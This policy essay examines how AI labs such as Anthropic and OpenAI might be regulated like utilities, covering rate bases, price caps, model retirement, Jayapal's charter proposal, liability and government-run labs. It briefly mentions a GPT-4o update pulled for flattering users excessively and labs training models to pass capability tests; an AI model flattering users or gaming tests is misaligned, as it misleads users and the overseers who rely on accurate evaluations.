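The $20 billion rate base is an assumption, and Anthropic owns much less equipment than its size might suggest. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. If the rate base contained nothing else, the return would be about $12 million a quarter instead of $500 million. Equipment from earlier years would raise the return somewhat. The company's $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit would raise it little, because commissions usually count only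 the money a utility needs for day-to-day operations.

The rest of the equipment belongs to other companies. By June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Under a newer program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated buildings. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent under these five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest.

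Under the formula, rent is an operating cost, so Anthropic would recover it but earn no return on it. If the regulator treated $125.2 billion of leased chips as Anthropic's own capital, Anthropic would earn a return of $3.13 billion a quarter on them. The regulator would then have to remove the rent from operating costs, because the rent already includes a profit for the chips' owners and customers would otherwise pay for the same capital twice.

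Long contracts also make it harder to decide how much current customers should pay. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements last 20 years, with payments due whether or not the company uses the capacity, while some of its chip leases last five years. Today's customers might reasonably object to paying for a gas plant meant to power models that will run on chips four generations from now.

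#### Training runs

Training a model resembles building a factory, because the company spends the money first and sells the output later. But American accounting rules mostly treat research and development as an immediate expense. A utility regulator could instead treat training as a capital investment, which would change how much customers paid and when.

Take a training run that costs $4 billion, with the same return of 2.5% a quarter on whatever customers have not yet repaid:

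| Treatment | Charge in the first quarter | Total charge | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate expense | $4 billion | $4 billion | One quarter |
| Asset with a one-year life | $1.1 billion | $4.25 billion | Four quarters |
| Asset with a four-year life | $0.35 billion | $4.85 billion | Sixteen quarters |

Spreading a model's cost over four years would keep the first bills low, which a commission under political pressure would like. But Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, so customers would still be paying for a model long after most of them had stopped using it. Telephone regulators made a similar mistake before the breakup of AT&T in 1984. They kept bills down by assuming that equipment would last for decades, which left the companies with equipment valued at billions of dollars on their books but worth much less.

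A one-year life would be more realistic, although a model can keep some value after the lab stops selling it. Engineers may use it to generate training data or to help build its successor. A regulator would have to decide how much of the old model's cost to charge to the new model's customers.

Labs could not switch to whichever accounting treatment was most profitable at the time. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court let the commission keep old well-drilling costs out of a gas company's rate base because the company had already charged them as expenses. Otherwise customers might have paid for the wells twice. Labs that have expensed their training runs would face the same objection if they later asked to earn a return on that spending.

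#### Failed runs

Sometimes a lab spends heavily on a model that turns out too weak to sell. A regulator that applied the used-and-useful test strictly would make shareholders pay for it, while one that relied on prudence would let the lab charge customers for it if the attempt had been reasonable.

Natural gas is a better comparison than power plants. Companies drilling for gas often find nothing, and federal regulators counted the cost of these dry holes as part of the cost of finding gas. Failed training runs are similar, since nobody can develop new models without some failures.

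If shareholders had to pay for failed training runs, they would need a much higher return on successful ones. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion on five runs of equal cost. One fails, and the other four produce models that last a year. Investors who require a 10% return must get back $22 billion. If only the $16 billion spent on successful models enters the rate base, the allowed return has to be 37.5%. A commission might find that figure impossible to defend in public, even if it had sound reasons for approving it.

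### The incentive to own too much

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated company may buy too much capital if it earns a profit only on capital. Their result holds only when the allowed return is higher than the company's true cost of raising money.

Let R be revenue, L the amount of labor, w the wage, K the amount of capital, r the true cost of capital and s the allowed return. Leaving out depreciation, the company maximizes its profit, R − wL − rK, while the regulator requires that

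R − wL ≤ sK

If s is greater than r and the limit is actually holding profits down, another dollar of capital raises the amount the company may keep. It therefore behaves as though capital cost

r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit binds. This is less than r, so the company uses more capital and less labor than the cheapest method would require. If s equals r, the company gains nothing from extra capital. If s is below r, every new investment loses money, and the company would prefer not to invest at all.

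In a hypothetical case, a lab can rent a set of chips for $1.2 billion a year or buy them for $5 billion. The chips last five years, raising money costs the lab 8% a year, and the regulator lets it earn 10%. If the lab rents, customers pay $6 billion in total. If it buys, they repay the $5 billion plus a 10% return each year on the unpaid balance, which falls from $5 billion in the first year to $1 billion in the last. That return adds up to $1.5 billion. The lab would choose to buy because its shareholders would get $300 million more than their capital cost them, even though customers would pay $500 million more than if it had rented.

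Economists have disagreed for decades about how large this effect is. Studies of American power companies by Leon Courville and Robert Spann, both published in 1974, found the effect, but William Boyes found no sign of it two years later. Paul Joskow pointed out that commissions don't adjust prices continuously. Between rate cases a company keeps whatever it saves, so it has an incentive to avoid waste. Averch and Johnson left out this incentive.

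Later evidence is more favorable to them. Steve Cicala (2015) compared coal plants in states that had ended cost-of-service regulation of power generation with similar plants elsewhere. The deregulated plants paid less for coal and tended to choose less capital-intensive ways of reducing sulfur pollution. Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis found that when regulators raised the allowed return on shareholders' money by one percentage point, utilities increased new capital investment by about 5% in response.

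AI labs already want more computing power than they can get, so regulation that rewarded owning it could push them to build even more. It would also give them a reason to buy equipment instead of leasing it and to argue that training runs should count as assets. But these incentives depend on the regulator's limit actually constraining the lab. If competition stopped a lab from charging its approved prices, as it might have stopped Anthropic from raising prices by 6%, the lab could not count on earning a profit on extra chips, and the incentive to buy them would weaken or disappear.

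### Price caps

A price cap avoids some of these problems by limiting prices without adding up a company's costs every year. Stephen Littlechild, a British economist, proposed one in 1983 for British Telecom, which the government was about to privatize. The usual formula is

This year's price ≤ last year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

A price cap lets a company raise its average prices each year by inflation minus X, where X is the rate at which the regulator expects the company to become more efficient than the economy as a whole. Britain set X at 3% for British Telecom, so with inflation at 5%, the company could raise its prices by an average of 2%. If it cut costs faster than expected, it kept the extra profit until the next review, however little capital it used. The FCC adopted a similar cap for AT&T in 1989.

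Choosing X for AI would be extremely hard. An error of one or two percentage points mattered to telephone companies, and an AI regulator could easily be wrong by thirty. Zhang and colleagues found that prices fell 71% a year for a given level of capability, but that the prices customers actually paid fell 17% a year. Setting X by the first figure would lower a $10 cap to $2.90 in a year, and setting it by the second would lower it to $8.30. If the lab's cost per sale turned out to be $5, it would lose $2.10 on each sale under the first cap and make $3.30 under the second.

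The cap would also need to cover new models, which account for most of the fall in prices. The FCC left new telephone services out of its caps at first. If an AI regulator did the same, a lab could escape the cap by releasing a slightly different model under a new name. To prevent this, the regulator would have to test models' capability and set a price for each level. Labs would then have a strong incentive to train their models for the tests.

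A company under a price cap can save money by making its product worse. David Sappington's survey of American telephone companies found that price caps had mixed effects on service quality. A lab would have more ways than a telephone company to cut quality without customers noticing. It could have the model reason for less time or swap in a cheaper one during busy hours. It could also raise the price of a task by dividing the same text into more tokens.

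### Research and the pace of development

Price regulation would also give a commission power over how fast a lab developed new models. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, or about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. It spent about 55 cents of each dollar on all its computing and infrastructure, including serving customers. Most of the 40-cent difference presumably went to research and training.

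Customers happy with the current model could object to paying for the next one, and consumer advocates would probably make that argument in a rate case. If the commission agreed and left the 40 cents out of the price, customers would get a large, immediate price cut. The lab would have little money for new models, and unregulated competitors would soon overtake it.

A commission that let labs recover every research cost through their prices would encourage them to spend more. Labs now risk losing what they spend on training if customers prefer another model. If repayment were guaranteed, they could afford larger and more frequent training runs, and investors would have less reason to ask whether the results were worth the money.

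Regulated companies have differed in how much they spend on research. AT&T's telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor, partly through charges included in customers' telephone bills. Electric companies, which also had regulated prices and captive customers, have typically spent well under 1% of their revenue on research. Chunrong Ai and David Sappington found that telephone companies modernized their networks more under price caps and similar plans than under traditional profit regulation, though their total investment did not differ consistently.

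Rate regulation would be an unreliable way to slow AI development. A commission could refuse to let a lab recover the cost of large training runs from its customers, but it would base that decision on whether customers were getting good value, and a dangerous model may be excellent value.

### The lowest prices the Constitution allows

A regulator cannot set prices as low as it likes, because courts treat prices that are too low as a taking of the company's property without just compensation. Lawyers call such prices "confiscatory."

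In *Bluefield Waterworks v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the Supreme Court rejected prices that gave a West Virginia water company a return of about 6%. It held that a utility may earn what investors in the same region earn on other businesses with similar risks, but has no constitutional right to the profits of "speculative ventures".

*Hope* gave regulators more freedom. Federal regulators had cut a gas company's prices by at least $3.6 million a year, leaving it a return of 6.5% on what it had actually invested. The company argued that its property was worth much more. The Court upheld the cut, holding that prices should be judged by their overall result for the company, not by the method used to calculate them. It said the return should be comparable to that of businesses with similar risks, and high enough for the company to maintain its credit and raise new capital.

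The Court also refused to base prices on a company's market value, because that value depends on the prices the company can charge. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 paid for the profits they expected an unregulated company to make. Under *Hope*, a regulator could allow only a fair return on the money Anthropic had invested in its business, even if the share price collapsed as a result.

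*Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989) applied the same approach to failed projects. A Pennsylvania power company had spent about $35 million planning nuclear plants that it later canceled. State regulators agreed that the spending was prudent, but a state law barred the company from charging customers for plants that never operated. The Supreme Court upheld this use of the used-and-useful test, partly because the loss was only about 1.9% of the company's rate base.

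Labs would have a stronger case if regulators excluded the cost of failed training runs, because one large failure could cost far more than 1.9% of the capital invested. *Duquesne* also warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it arbitrarily switched methods, making investors pay for bad investments and then denying them the rewards of good ones. A regulator could face that objection if it made shareholders pay for failed runs and capped the profit on successful ones at an ordinary utility's return.

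None of these cases guarantees a profit. In 1945 the Supreme Court upheld a fare cut for a private San Francisco streetcar company that was losing passengers to competitors. It held that the Constitution does not restore value that a business has lost to economic forces. If a lab couldn't cover its costs because customers preferred cheaper models, its regulator would not have to rescue it.

### Duties without price control

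Utility duties don't have to come with price control. The FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules, for example, did not set broadband prices in advance.

Since 1980, railroads have set most of their own prices. A customer can challenge a price as unreasonable only if the railroad faces no effective competition and charges more than 180% of the shipment's variable cost. The 180% threshold would be useless for AI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers, but it still made an operating loss because most of its costs lie elsewhere. The requirement to show a lack of competition would be easier to apply to AI labs.

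Few of the leading advocates of utility rules for AI want a commission to approve every price. Vipra and Korinek come closest, suggesting that regulators might have to ensure reasonable prices if a monopoly or oligopoly emerged. Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality bill would let labs set their own prices.

Even an equal-treatment rule would require some of the accounting done in a rate case. If a lab justified a discount by citing lower costs, the regulator would have to check those costs, but only the ones that differed between customers. It would not have to decide what a training run was worth or how much profit the lab should make.

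## What permissions, separations and liability rules would a regulated AI lab face?

A lab that Congress regulated like a traditional utility would need official permission to expand, merge, issue shares or retire a service. Congress could also make it sell parts of its business. In exchange, the lab might owe less when its service failed. The fullest current proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington, would make AI companies break up their businesses and get permission to operate, but would not protect them from lawsuits.

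### Permission to enter and build

Many utilities can't build a major facility until a regulator grants a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", a finding that the public needs it. For telephone carriers, section 214 of the Communications Act, *Extension of lines or discontinuance of service*, requires a certificate before a carrier builds or operates a new interstate line. The FCC must notify the secretary of defense and the governors of the states involved, who have a right to be heard. If a carrier goes ahead without a certificate, a court can stop it at the request of the federal government, an affected state or "any party in interest".

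Rules that require companies to show a public need before they build keep them from building duplicate facilities and charging customers for them. For AI, such rules might apply to a data center, a large training run or the release of a model. If three labs already sold comparable models, a fourth would have to convince the regulator that the public needed another. The model's safety would be a separate question, as it has been for nuclear plants. To build one, a power company typically needed a federal safety license and a state finding that customers needed the electricity.

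Certificates of need have a poor record in industries where companies can compete. From 1950 to 1974, the board that regulated American airlines received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and it approved none. Congress loosened section 214 of the Communications Act in 1996 by exempting extensions of existing lines. Competition among AI labs does much to hold down prices, and a certificate rule would let the existing labs argue against every newcomer.

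Section 214 also lets the FCC order a carrier to add facilities if the public reasonably needs them and the carrier can afford them. With a similar power, an AI regulator could order a lab to rent more computers during a shortage instead of lowering its customers' usage limits. The statutory fine is $1,200 a day before any inflation adjustment, so Congress would need to set a much larger one to influence a frontier lab.

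### Mergers, shares and accounts

Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, electric companies regulated by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) need its approval to merge. They have to show that the merger is consistent with the public interest, whereas in an ordinary antitrust case the government has to prove that a merger would probably harm competition.

A rule for AI labs would need broad wording to cover the deals they make. One limited to mergers would probably miss Google's deal with Windsurf, for example, because Google hired the coding company's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company.

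The same act requires many electric companies to get approval before they issue shares or take on long-term debt, so that they don't borrow so much that service suffers. A similar rule for AI would have required Anthropic to get approval for its $81.3 billion stock offering. But Anthropic's largest obligations are the $895.4 billion it has promised to spend, mostly on computing. A rule about shares and debt might not cover those contracts, so a statute meant to keep a lab solvent would have to include them.

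FERC also tells electric companies how to keep their accounts and publishes their annual reports. Section 215 of the Communications Act requires the FCC to examine telephone companies' dealings with suppliers of equipment, research and finance, along with any contract that stops the other party from dealing with a competing carrier. An AI regulator with these powers could check the labs' agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft for exclusive terms.

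Congress has been more interested in safety reports than in financial accounts. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, would make large frontier developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later introduced a bill on audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A regulator could learn about a dangerous model from such reports, but not whether a lab was overpaying a cloud company that owned part of it.

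### Would OpenAI have needed permission to retire GPT-4o?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer style, from ChatGPT the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

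Since 1943, section 214 of the Communications Act has forbidden a carrier to "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community" until the FCC certifies that the public won't suffer. OpenAI isn't a carrier, so it didn't need certification to retire GPT-4o. If Congress copied the rule into an AI statute, whether a lab needed certification to retire a model would depend on what counted as the service.

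OpenAI would argue that the service was ChatGPT, which never stopped. Section 214 supports that argument, because it lets a carrier replace equipment without a certificate if the change doesn't harm the adequacy or quality of the service. The FCC makes a similar distinction for copper telephone wires. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026) explains that a carrier retiring copper no longer has to file a notice with the FCC, but still needs its approval if the retirement ends a service. GPT-4o's users would reply that they had chosen a particular model by name and that its replacement behaved differently. That reply would be reasonable, since OpenAI listed the models separately and let customers pick.

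If GPT-4o did count as a service, the regulator would have to decide whether the public could do without it. The FCC has traditionally weighed five factors, which could apply to the model's retirement in February 2026 as follows.

| What the FCC weighs | How it might apply to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| The cost to the company of continuing | OpenAI would have to reserve computers and staff for a model that few people used |
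| The public's need for this kind of service | Strong for AI chat in general |
| The need for these particular facilities | Weak for most users, but strong for those who wanted GPT-4o's style |
| Whether adequate alternatives exist | Newer models were more capable; no other company could offer GPT-4o, because OpenAI had not published its weights |
| Whether the alternatives cost more | ChatGPT subscribers could use newer models without changing plans |

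OpenAI would probably have won approval, but it would have had to wait. Under the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), an application to end any service takes effect automatically after 31 days unless the commission steps in. The same rule for AI would have prevented the overnight removal in August 2025 and roughly doubled the notice users got in February.

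Businesses that use a model through an API have a stronger claim to notice of its retirement than people who enjoy chatting with it, because the businesses may need months to test a replacement. A regulator could let a lab close an old model to new customers while existing ones finish moving. The FCC now gives telephone companies blanket permission to "grandfather" older copper services in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders* (2026).

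Grandfathering existing customers can get expensive if it never ends. The FCC's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) cites one company that reported spending about $6 billion a year to maintain copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. Labs would have the same problem if they had to keep running old models on chips they could otherwise use for newer ones.

A lab may also need to withdraw a model quickly because it is harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users too much. Section 214 lets the FCC authorize an emergency shutdown, but the carrier has to request it first. An AI statute should let a lab withdraw a dangerous model first and justify the decision afterward.

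### Separating businesses

Structural separation removes a conflict of interest by stopping one company from owning both sides of a transaction. In 1906, after railroads favored their own coal for years, Congress barred them from carrying most goods they produced or owned. Three years later, the Supreme Court read the law narrowly and allowed a railroad to carry coal for a mining company in which it held shares. A separation rule can fail if it doesn't say what counts as ownership.

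A separation rule could divide the AI supply chain at several points. Keeping cloud companies out of the model business would end their incentive to save scarce computers for their own models. Keeping labs out of applications would protect coding startups that buy access to Anthropic's models and compete with its own product, Claude Code. Separation would be easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment, because a regulator wouldn't have to judge whether each delay or price difference was fair.

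Separation would also be much more disruptive. Google designs chips, runs data centers, trains models and sells applications, and can adjust each to suit the others. If separation made Google's models more expensive to run, customers would pay part of the added cost.

### Jayapal's charter

On October 1, 2026, Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal proposed a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) compares the proposal to national bank charters combined with the federal testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. She argues that Congress has treated privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and monopoly as separate problems, letting industry lobbyists stall one narrow bill after another.

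Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives most of the known details of the proposal. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve the others and oversee all of them. Every charter would need approval again after ten years.

The bank comparison is weakest on congressional approval. A national bank gets its charter from a Treasury official, not from Congress, and bank charters haven't had expiration dates since 1927. Congressional approval is closer to how the early United States worked, when legislatures passed a separate act for almost every corporation. States largely gave that up during the nineteenth century, partly because it encouraged bribery and favoritism. Voting on each company would invite the same problems, and hundreds of AI companies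 around the world are already worth more than $1 billion. No AI bill reached the House floor over the summer, and Congress could shut down a company just by failing to vote, unless the final law let the company keep operating in the meantime.

#### What a company would have to give up

A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also prohibit shared directors, cross-ownership of shares and exclusive bundles.

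The separation rules would affect Google most, because it would have to separate its models from its chips, data centers and search engine. Amazon also combines AI models with other businesses, including computing and groceries. Anthropic is closer to the kind of company the framework allows, but Amazon and Google might have to sell their stakes in it.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The framework is only an outline, so a bill could add these details, but the definitions would determine much of the law's effect. Anthropic leases most of its chips, and "own" might not cover leasing. ChatGPT searches the web to answer questions, which might put OpenAI in the search business. A hospital that trains a small model to read X-rays could count as an AI company.

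#### Board seats, testing and shutdown orders

Each company would have to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and appoint an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complying with its charter. The three directors would learn a good deal about the company, but on a larger board the other directors could outvote them.

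A company would need federal approval to release a high-risk system, and would first have to show in an isolated government facility that the system was safe. After release, the company would have to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism, and federal safety inspectors could order it to shut the system down. The Constitution usually requires a hearing before the government takes property, but allows exceptions in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago law that let inspectors destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterward.

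Shutdown orders would work against the rule in section 214, which keeps a service running because people depend on it. If hospitals and banks had built their systems around a model, shutting it down could cause harm, so inspectors would need to be able to limit some uses and allow others to continue. They could not switch off copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The published outline is broad, but it isn't a complete utility law. It emphasizes safety, market structure and data, and the available accounts do not mention approved prices or a general duty to serve. A chartered lab could still deny a startup access to its model, although it might be less likely to do so if it could not own a competing business.

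### How utility law can reduce liability

Once a regulator has accepted a utility's price, customers generally can't win damages in court by arguing that it should have been lower. The Supreme Court applied this rule, known as the filed-rate doctrine, even to a price-fixing claim in 1922. A Minnesota manufacturer had accused several railroads of agreeing on their freight rates. The Court refused him damages because a federal commission had approved the rates, and paying him would have amounted to a private discount for one customer. The government could still have prosecuted the railroads.

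If AI labs filed their prices with a regulator, a startup could lose its right to sue them for damages over price-fixing. A law that only required labs to post prices on their own websites, as Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality bill would, probably wouldn't have this effect, because no regulator would have accepted the prices.

Tariffs can also limit what a utility owes for bad service. In 1921 the Supreme Court held that a telegraph company's filed limit on damages for garbled messages bound every sender, even one who had never agreed to it. AI labs already limit damages in their contracts, but courts can refuse to enforce terms they consider unfair. A limit approved by a regulator would be harder to challenge.

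In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court extended this kind of protection to claims by people who weren't customers. During the 1977 New York City blackout, Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building while going to get water. The power company, Consolidated Edison, had a contract with him for his apartment but with his landlord for the stairs. Another case had already established that the company's gross negligence caused the blackout. The court still held that the company owed Strauss no duty on the stairs, because otherwise millions of people could sue over a single failure.

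The same reasoning could help a lab if an outage stopped work at thousands of businesses. It would help less in many of the roughly 100 liability suits AI developers already face. Power companies are liable when someone touches a live wire that their negligence left in the street, and a chatbot that gives a person dangerous medical advice is closer to that case than to a blackout.

#### Ball's trade

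Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting labs from some lawsuits without applying the rest of utility law to them. The government would authorize private bodies to check whether a lab met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. Labs could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would be protected from tort suits (claims for injuries and losses) over customers' misuse of their models.

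Ball thinks an ordinary government agency would adapt too slowly to AI. He wants several private bodies to compete, so they can try different standards and different ways of checking whether labs meet them. They would examine a whole company, including its internal practices, because models change too often to be a stable target for regulation. He would not shield labs from civil rights or consumer protection claims.

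Competition among the certifiers is also the main danger, because labs could choose whichever one was least strict. Ball recognizes this risk and includes safeguards against it. The government would have to be willing to withdraw a lax certifier's authority, and that would require some of the technical expertise he doubts it can develop quickly.

The Great American AI Act draft borrows part of the structure. Its supporters say in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that "independent verification organizations" would audit labs' safety practices. The audits would be mandatory for large developers, while Ball would make certification optional and reward it.

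Jayapal would offer companies no such reward. Her framework would leave existing federal, state and local laws in force and make breaking them a charter violation too. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she describes the death of Sam, a 19-year-old who had asked ChatGPT how to use drugs responsibly. She says that it gave him false medical information and didn't alert anyone when he told it he was having trouble breathing. Under her plan, his mother could still sue, and OpenAI could also lose its charter. Under Ball's plan, the case might depend on whether asking for that advice counted as misuse, though his mother would have a strong argument that the product was at fault.

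### Who would regulate the labs?

Congress has usually given federal utility regulation to commissions whose members serve fixed terms. Until recently, it could also protect them from being fired over policy. President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his priorities, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this limit was unconstitutional, and they overruled whatever remained of a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

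The decision concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to cover most commissions that write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). An AI utility commission would almost certainly do all three. The Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack.

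FERC gives some idea of what to expect. Several of its former commissioners told Utility Dive that they didn't foresee much immediate change, but worried that policy could later swing after every presidential election and that commissioners might stop writing strong dissents for fear of losing their jobs. A president could also leave FERC with too few members to make decisions. It generally needs three of its five members to rule on mergers and gas pipelines, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC’s political independence*.

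For AI labs, the greater worry is that a president could use the commission too actively. The federal government buys AI models and has quarreled with companies that sell them. A president could fire commissioners who refused to punish a lab after such a quarrel. Under Jayapal's plan, inspectors could order shutdowns, and the president could probably fire the officials who supervised them too. Even her requirement that Congress approve the largest companies would give the president a say, because Congress would normally have to pass a law, which the president could veto. In 1832, Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States.

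Supporters of the decision see presidential control as an advantage because voters can hold a president responsible for what an agency does. A lab could still challenge an unlawful order in court, and the commission would have to give reasons for the order.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also limit the president's influence by requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. If four of five commissioners had to agree before the government could shut down a lab, a president would need support from the other party on a commission balanced between the parties. But the same rule could leave the commission unable to stop a dangerous model if seats were empty. States could also regulate labs through their own utility commissions, which *Slaughter* doesn't affect because it concerned the president's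 power over federal officials.

### Would the labs capture their regulator?

Economists have long warned that regulated companies can come to control their regulators. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Existing companies care intensely about a regulator's decisions and know more about the business than anyone else, while each customer has little at stake. The airline board, which rejected or ignored 79 applications, is a good example.

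Frontier labs would be well placed to do the same. They employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so a commission might have to hire from them and might lose its own staff to their better-paid jobs. The large labs could also afford hundreds of pages of compliance work that a small competitor could not. Ball gives political economy as one reason to avoid a single government regulator.

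Leaving labs unregulated doesn't remove their political influence, though, since they can lobby Congress and the White House instead. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that capture varies in degree and that lawmakers can often limit it. Many states, for instance, pay an independent office to represent households in electricity rate cases. Jayapal would let certified nonprofits test AI systems in use and have a bipartisan council of state attorneys general advise the new authority. The companies' charter fees would fund the authority, giving it a steady income but also a financial interest in keeping them in business.

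The risk of regulatory capture also depends on which powers the regulator has. Certificates of need are especially risky because established labs would benefit every time the regulator rejected a newcomer. Price regulation gives companies a reason to influence thousands of accounting decisions. A ban on owning certain businesses leaves less to argue about once the definitions are settled. If labs had to serve their competitors on equal terms, they would gain little from capturing the regulator except weak enforcement.

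## What would change if an AI lab became a government agency?

A regulated lab would still be a private business, but if it became an agency, its staff would be government officials, subject to laws written to restrain the government. They would have to defend policy changes in court, open their files to the public, hire under civil service rules and wait for Congress to approve their spending. Congress could waive most of these duties, as it has in part for the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Postal Service, but not the Constitution, which would limit how the lab treated its users' opinions, conversations and accounts.

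### Changing a model's behavior

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how agencies make rules. It defines a rule as a statement with future effect that carries out or prescribes law or policy. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, explain its decision, and wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This process often takes more than a year for an important rule.

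OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their models should behave, and revise them whenever they like. If a government lab issued such a document and it determined what users could get from the model, a court might treat it as a rule, which the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to open to public comment. A retraining run would be harder to call a rule, because new weights aren't a statement. The lab could also argue that it was only managing public property or benefits, which the act exempts from the comment process. In an emergency, it could skip the process for "good cause", which would probably cover withdrawing a faulty update, as OpenAI did within days of releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o.

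People harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because regulators hadn't explained why they didn't simply require airbags. Suppose a government lab stopped its model from discussing drug doses. Clinics that had built software on the model could sue, and the lab, unlike a private one, would have to show what evidence it had considered and why it had rejected obvious, narrower restrictions.

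### Public records and user data

Anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemption for trade secrets covers information that an agency obtained from outside the government, so it would protect a chip supplier's confidential prices but not training methods that government engineers developed. In a 1979 case about the Federal Reserve, the Supreme Court recognized a more limited protection for some commercial information that agencies produce.

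The lab could keep the weights of a dangerous model secret by classifying them. It might also argue that weights aren't "records". When people requested agencies' software in the 1990s, federal judges disagreed about whether software counted as a record.

Security research that couldn't be classified would be harder to protect from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy use the act's exemption for personnel rules to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. A report on how to get around a model's safeguards could be similarly hard to withhold, so Congress would do well to explicitly exempt model weights and unfixed vulnerabilities.

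The Privacy Act of 1974 covers files that an agency retrieves by a person's name or account number, which would include chat histories. The lab would have to publish a notice describing the files, keep only what it needed for an authorized purpose, and let citizens and permanent residents see and correct their records. It would usually need a user's written consent to share a conversation with another agency, but the exceptions are broad and include many law enforcement requests and "routine uses" announced in advance.

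The act also restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as what they say about politics or religion. An agency can keep such records only if a statute or the person authorizes it, or if the records fall within authorized law enforcement work. Chat histories contain many such statements, so the lab would need clear permission from users or Congress to store the histories or train a new model on them.

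### Hiring and pay

Pay on the government's main salary scale is capped at $197,200. Experienced staff in the top grade reach that cap in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers its employees around Dallas. Senior scientists can earn up to $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system and up to $209,600 elsewhere, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026).

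Agencies can ask to exceed these pay limits for "critical positions". In August, Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, told agencies they could request up to $253,100 without showing exceptional circumstances, and more with his approval as director of the personnel office. By law, the whole government can have only 800 such positions at a time. President Trump had already approved up to 400 for people working on national security investments.

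| Who | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Federal employee on the main salary scale | At most $197,200 |
| Senior federal scientist | At most $209,600 or $228,000 |
| Federal employee in a critical position | Usually at most $253,100 |
| National security investment specialist | At most $400,000 |
| OpenAI employee, stock alone, 2025 | $1.5 million on average |

A Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,000. Even if the government gave every critical position it has to a lab that size, four-fifths of the employees would still be under the ordinary limits.

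The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a new research center, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, estimates that people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often receive total compensation of twice the usual federal pay cap, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. These estimates are a better guide to what ordinary recruits would give up than an average, which a few huge awards can pull up.

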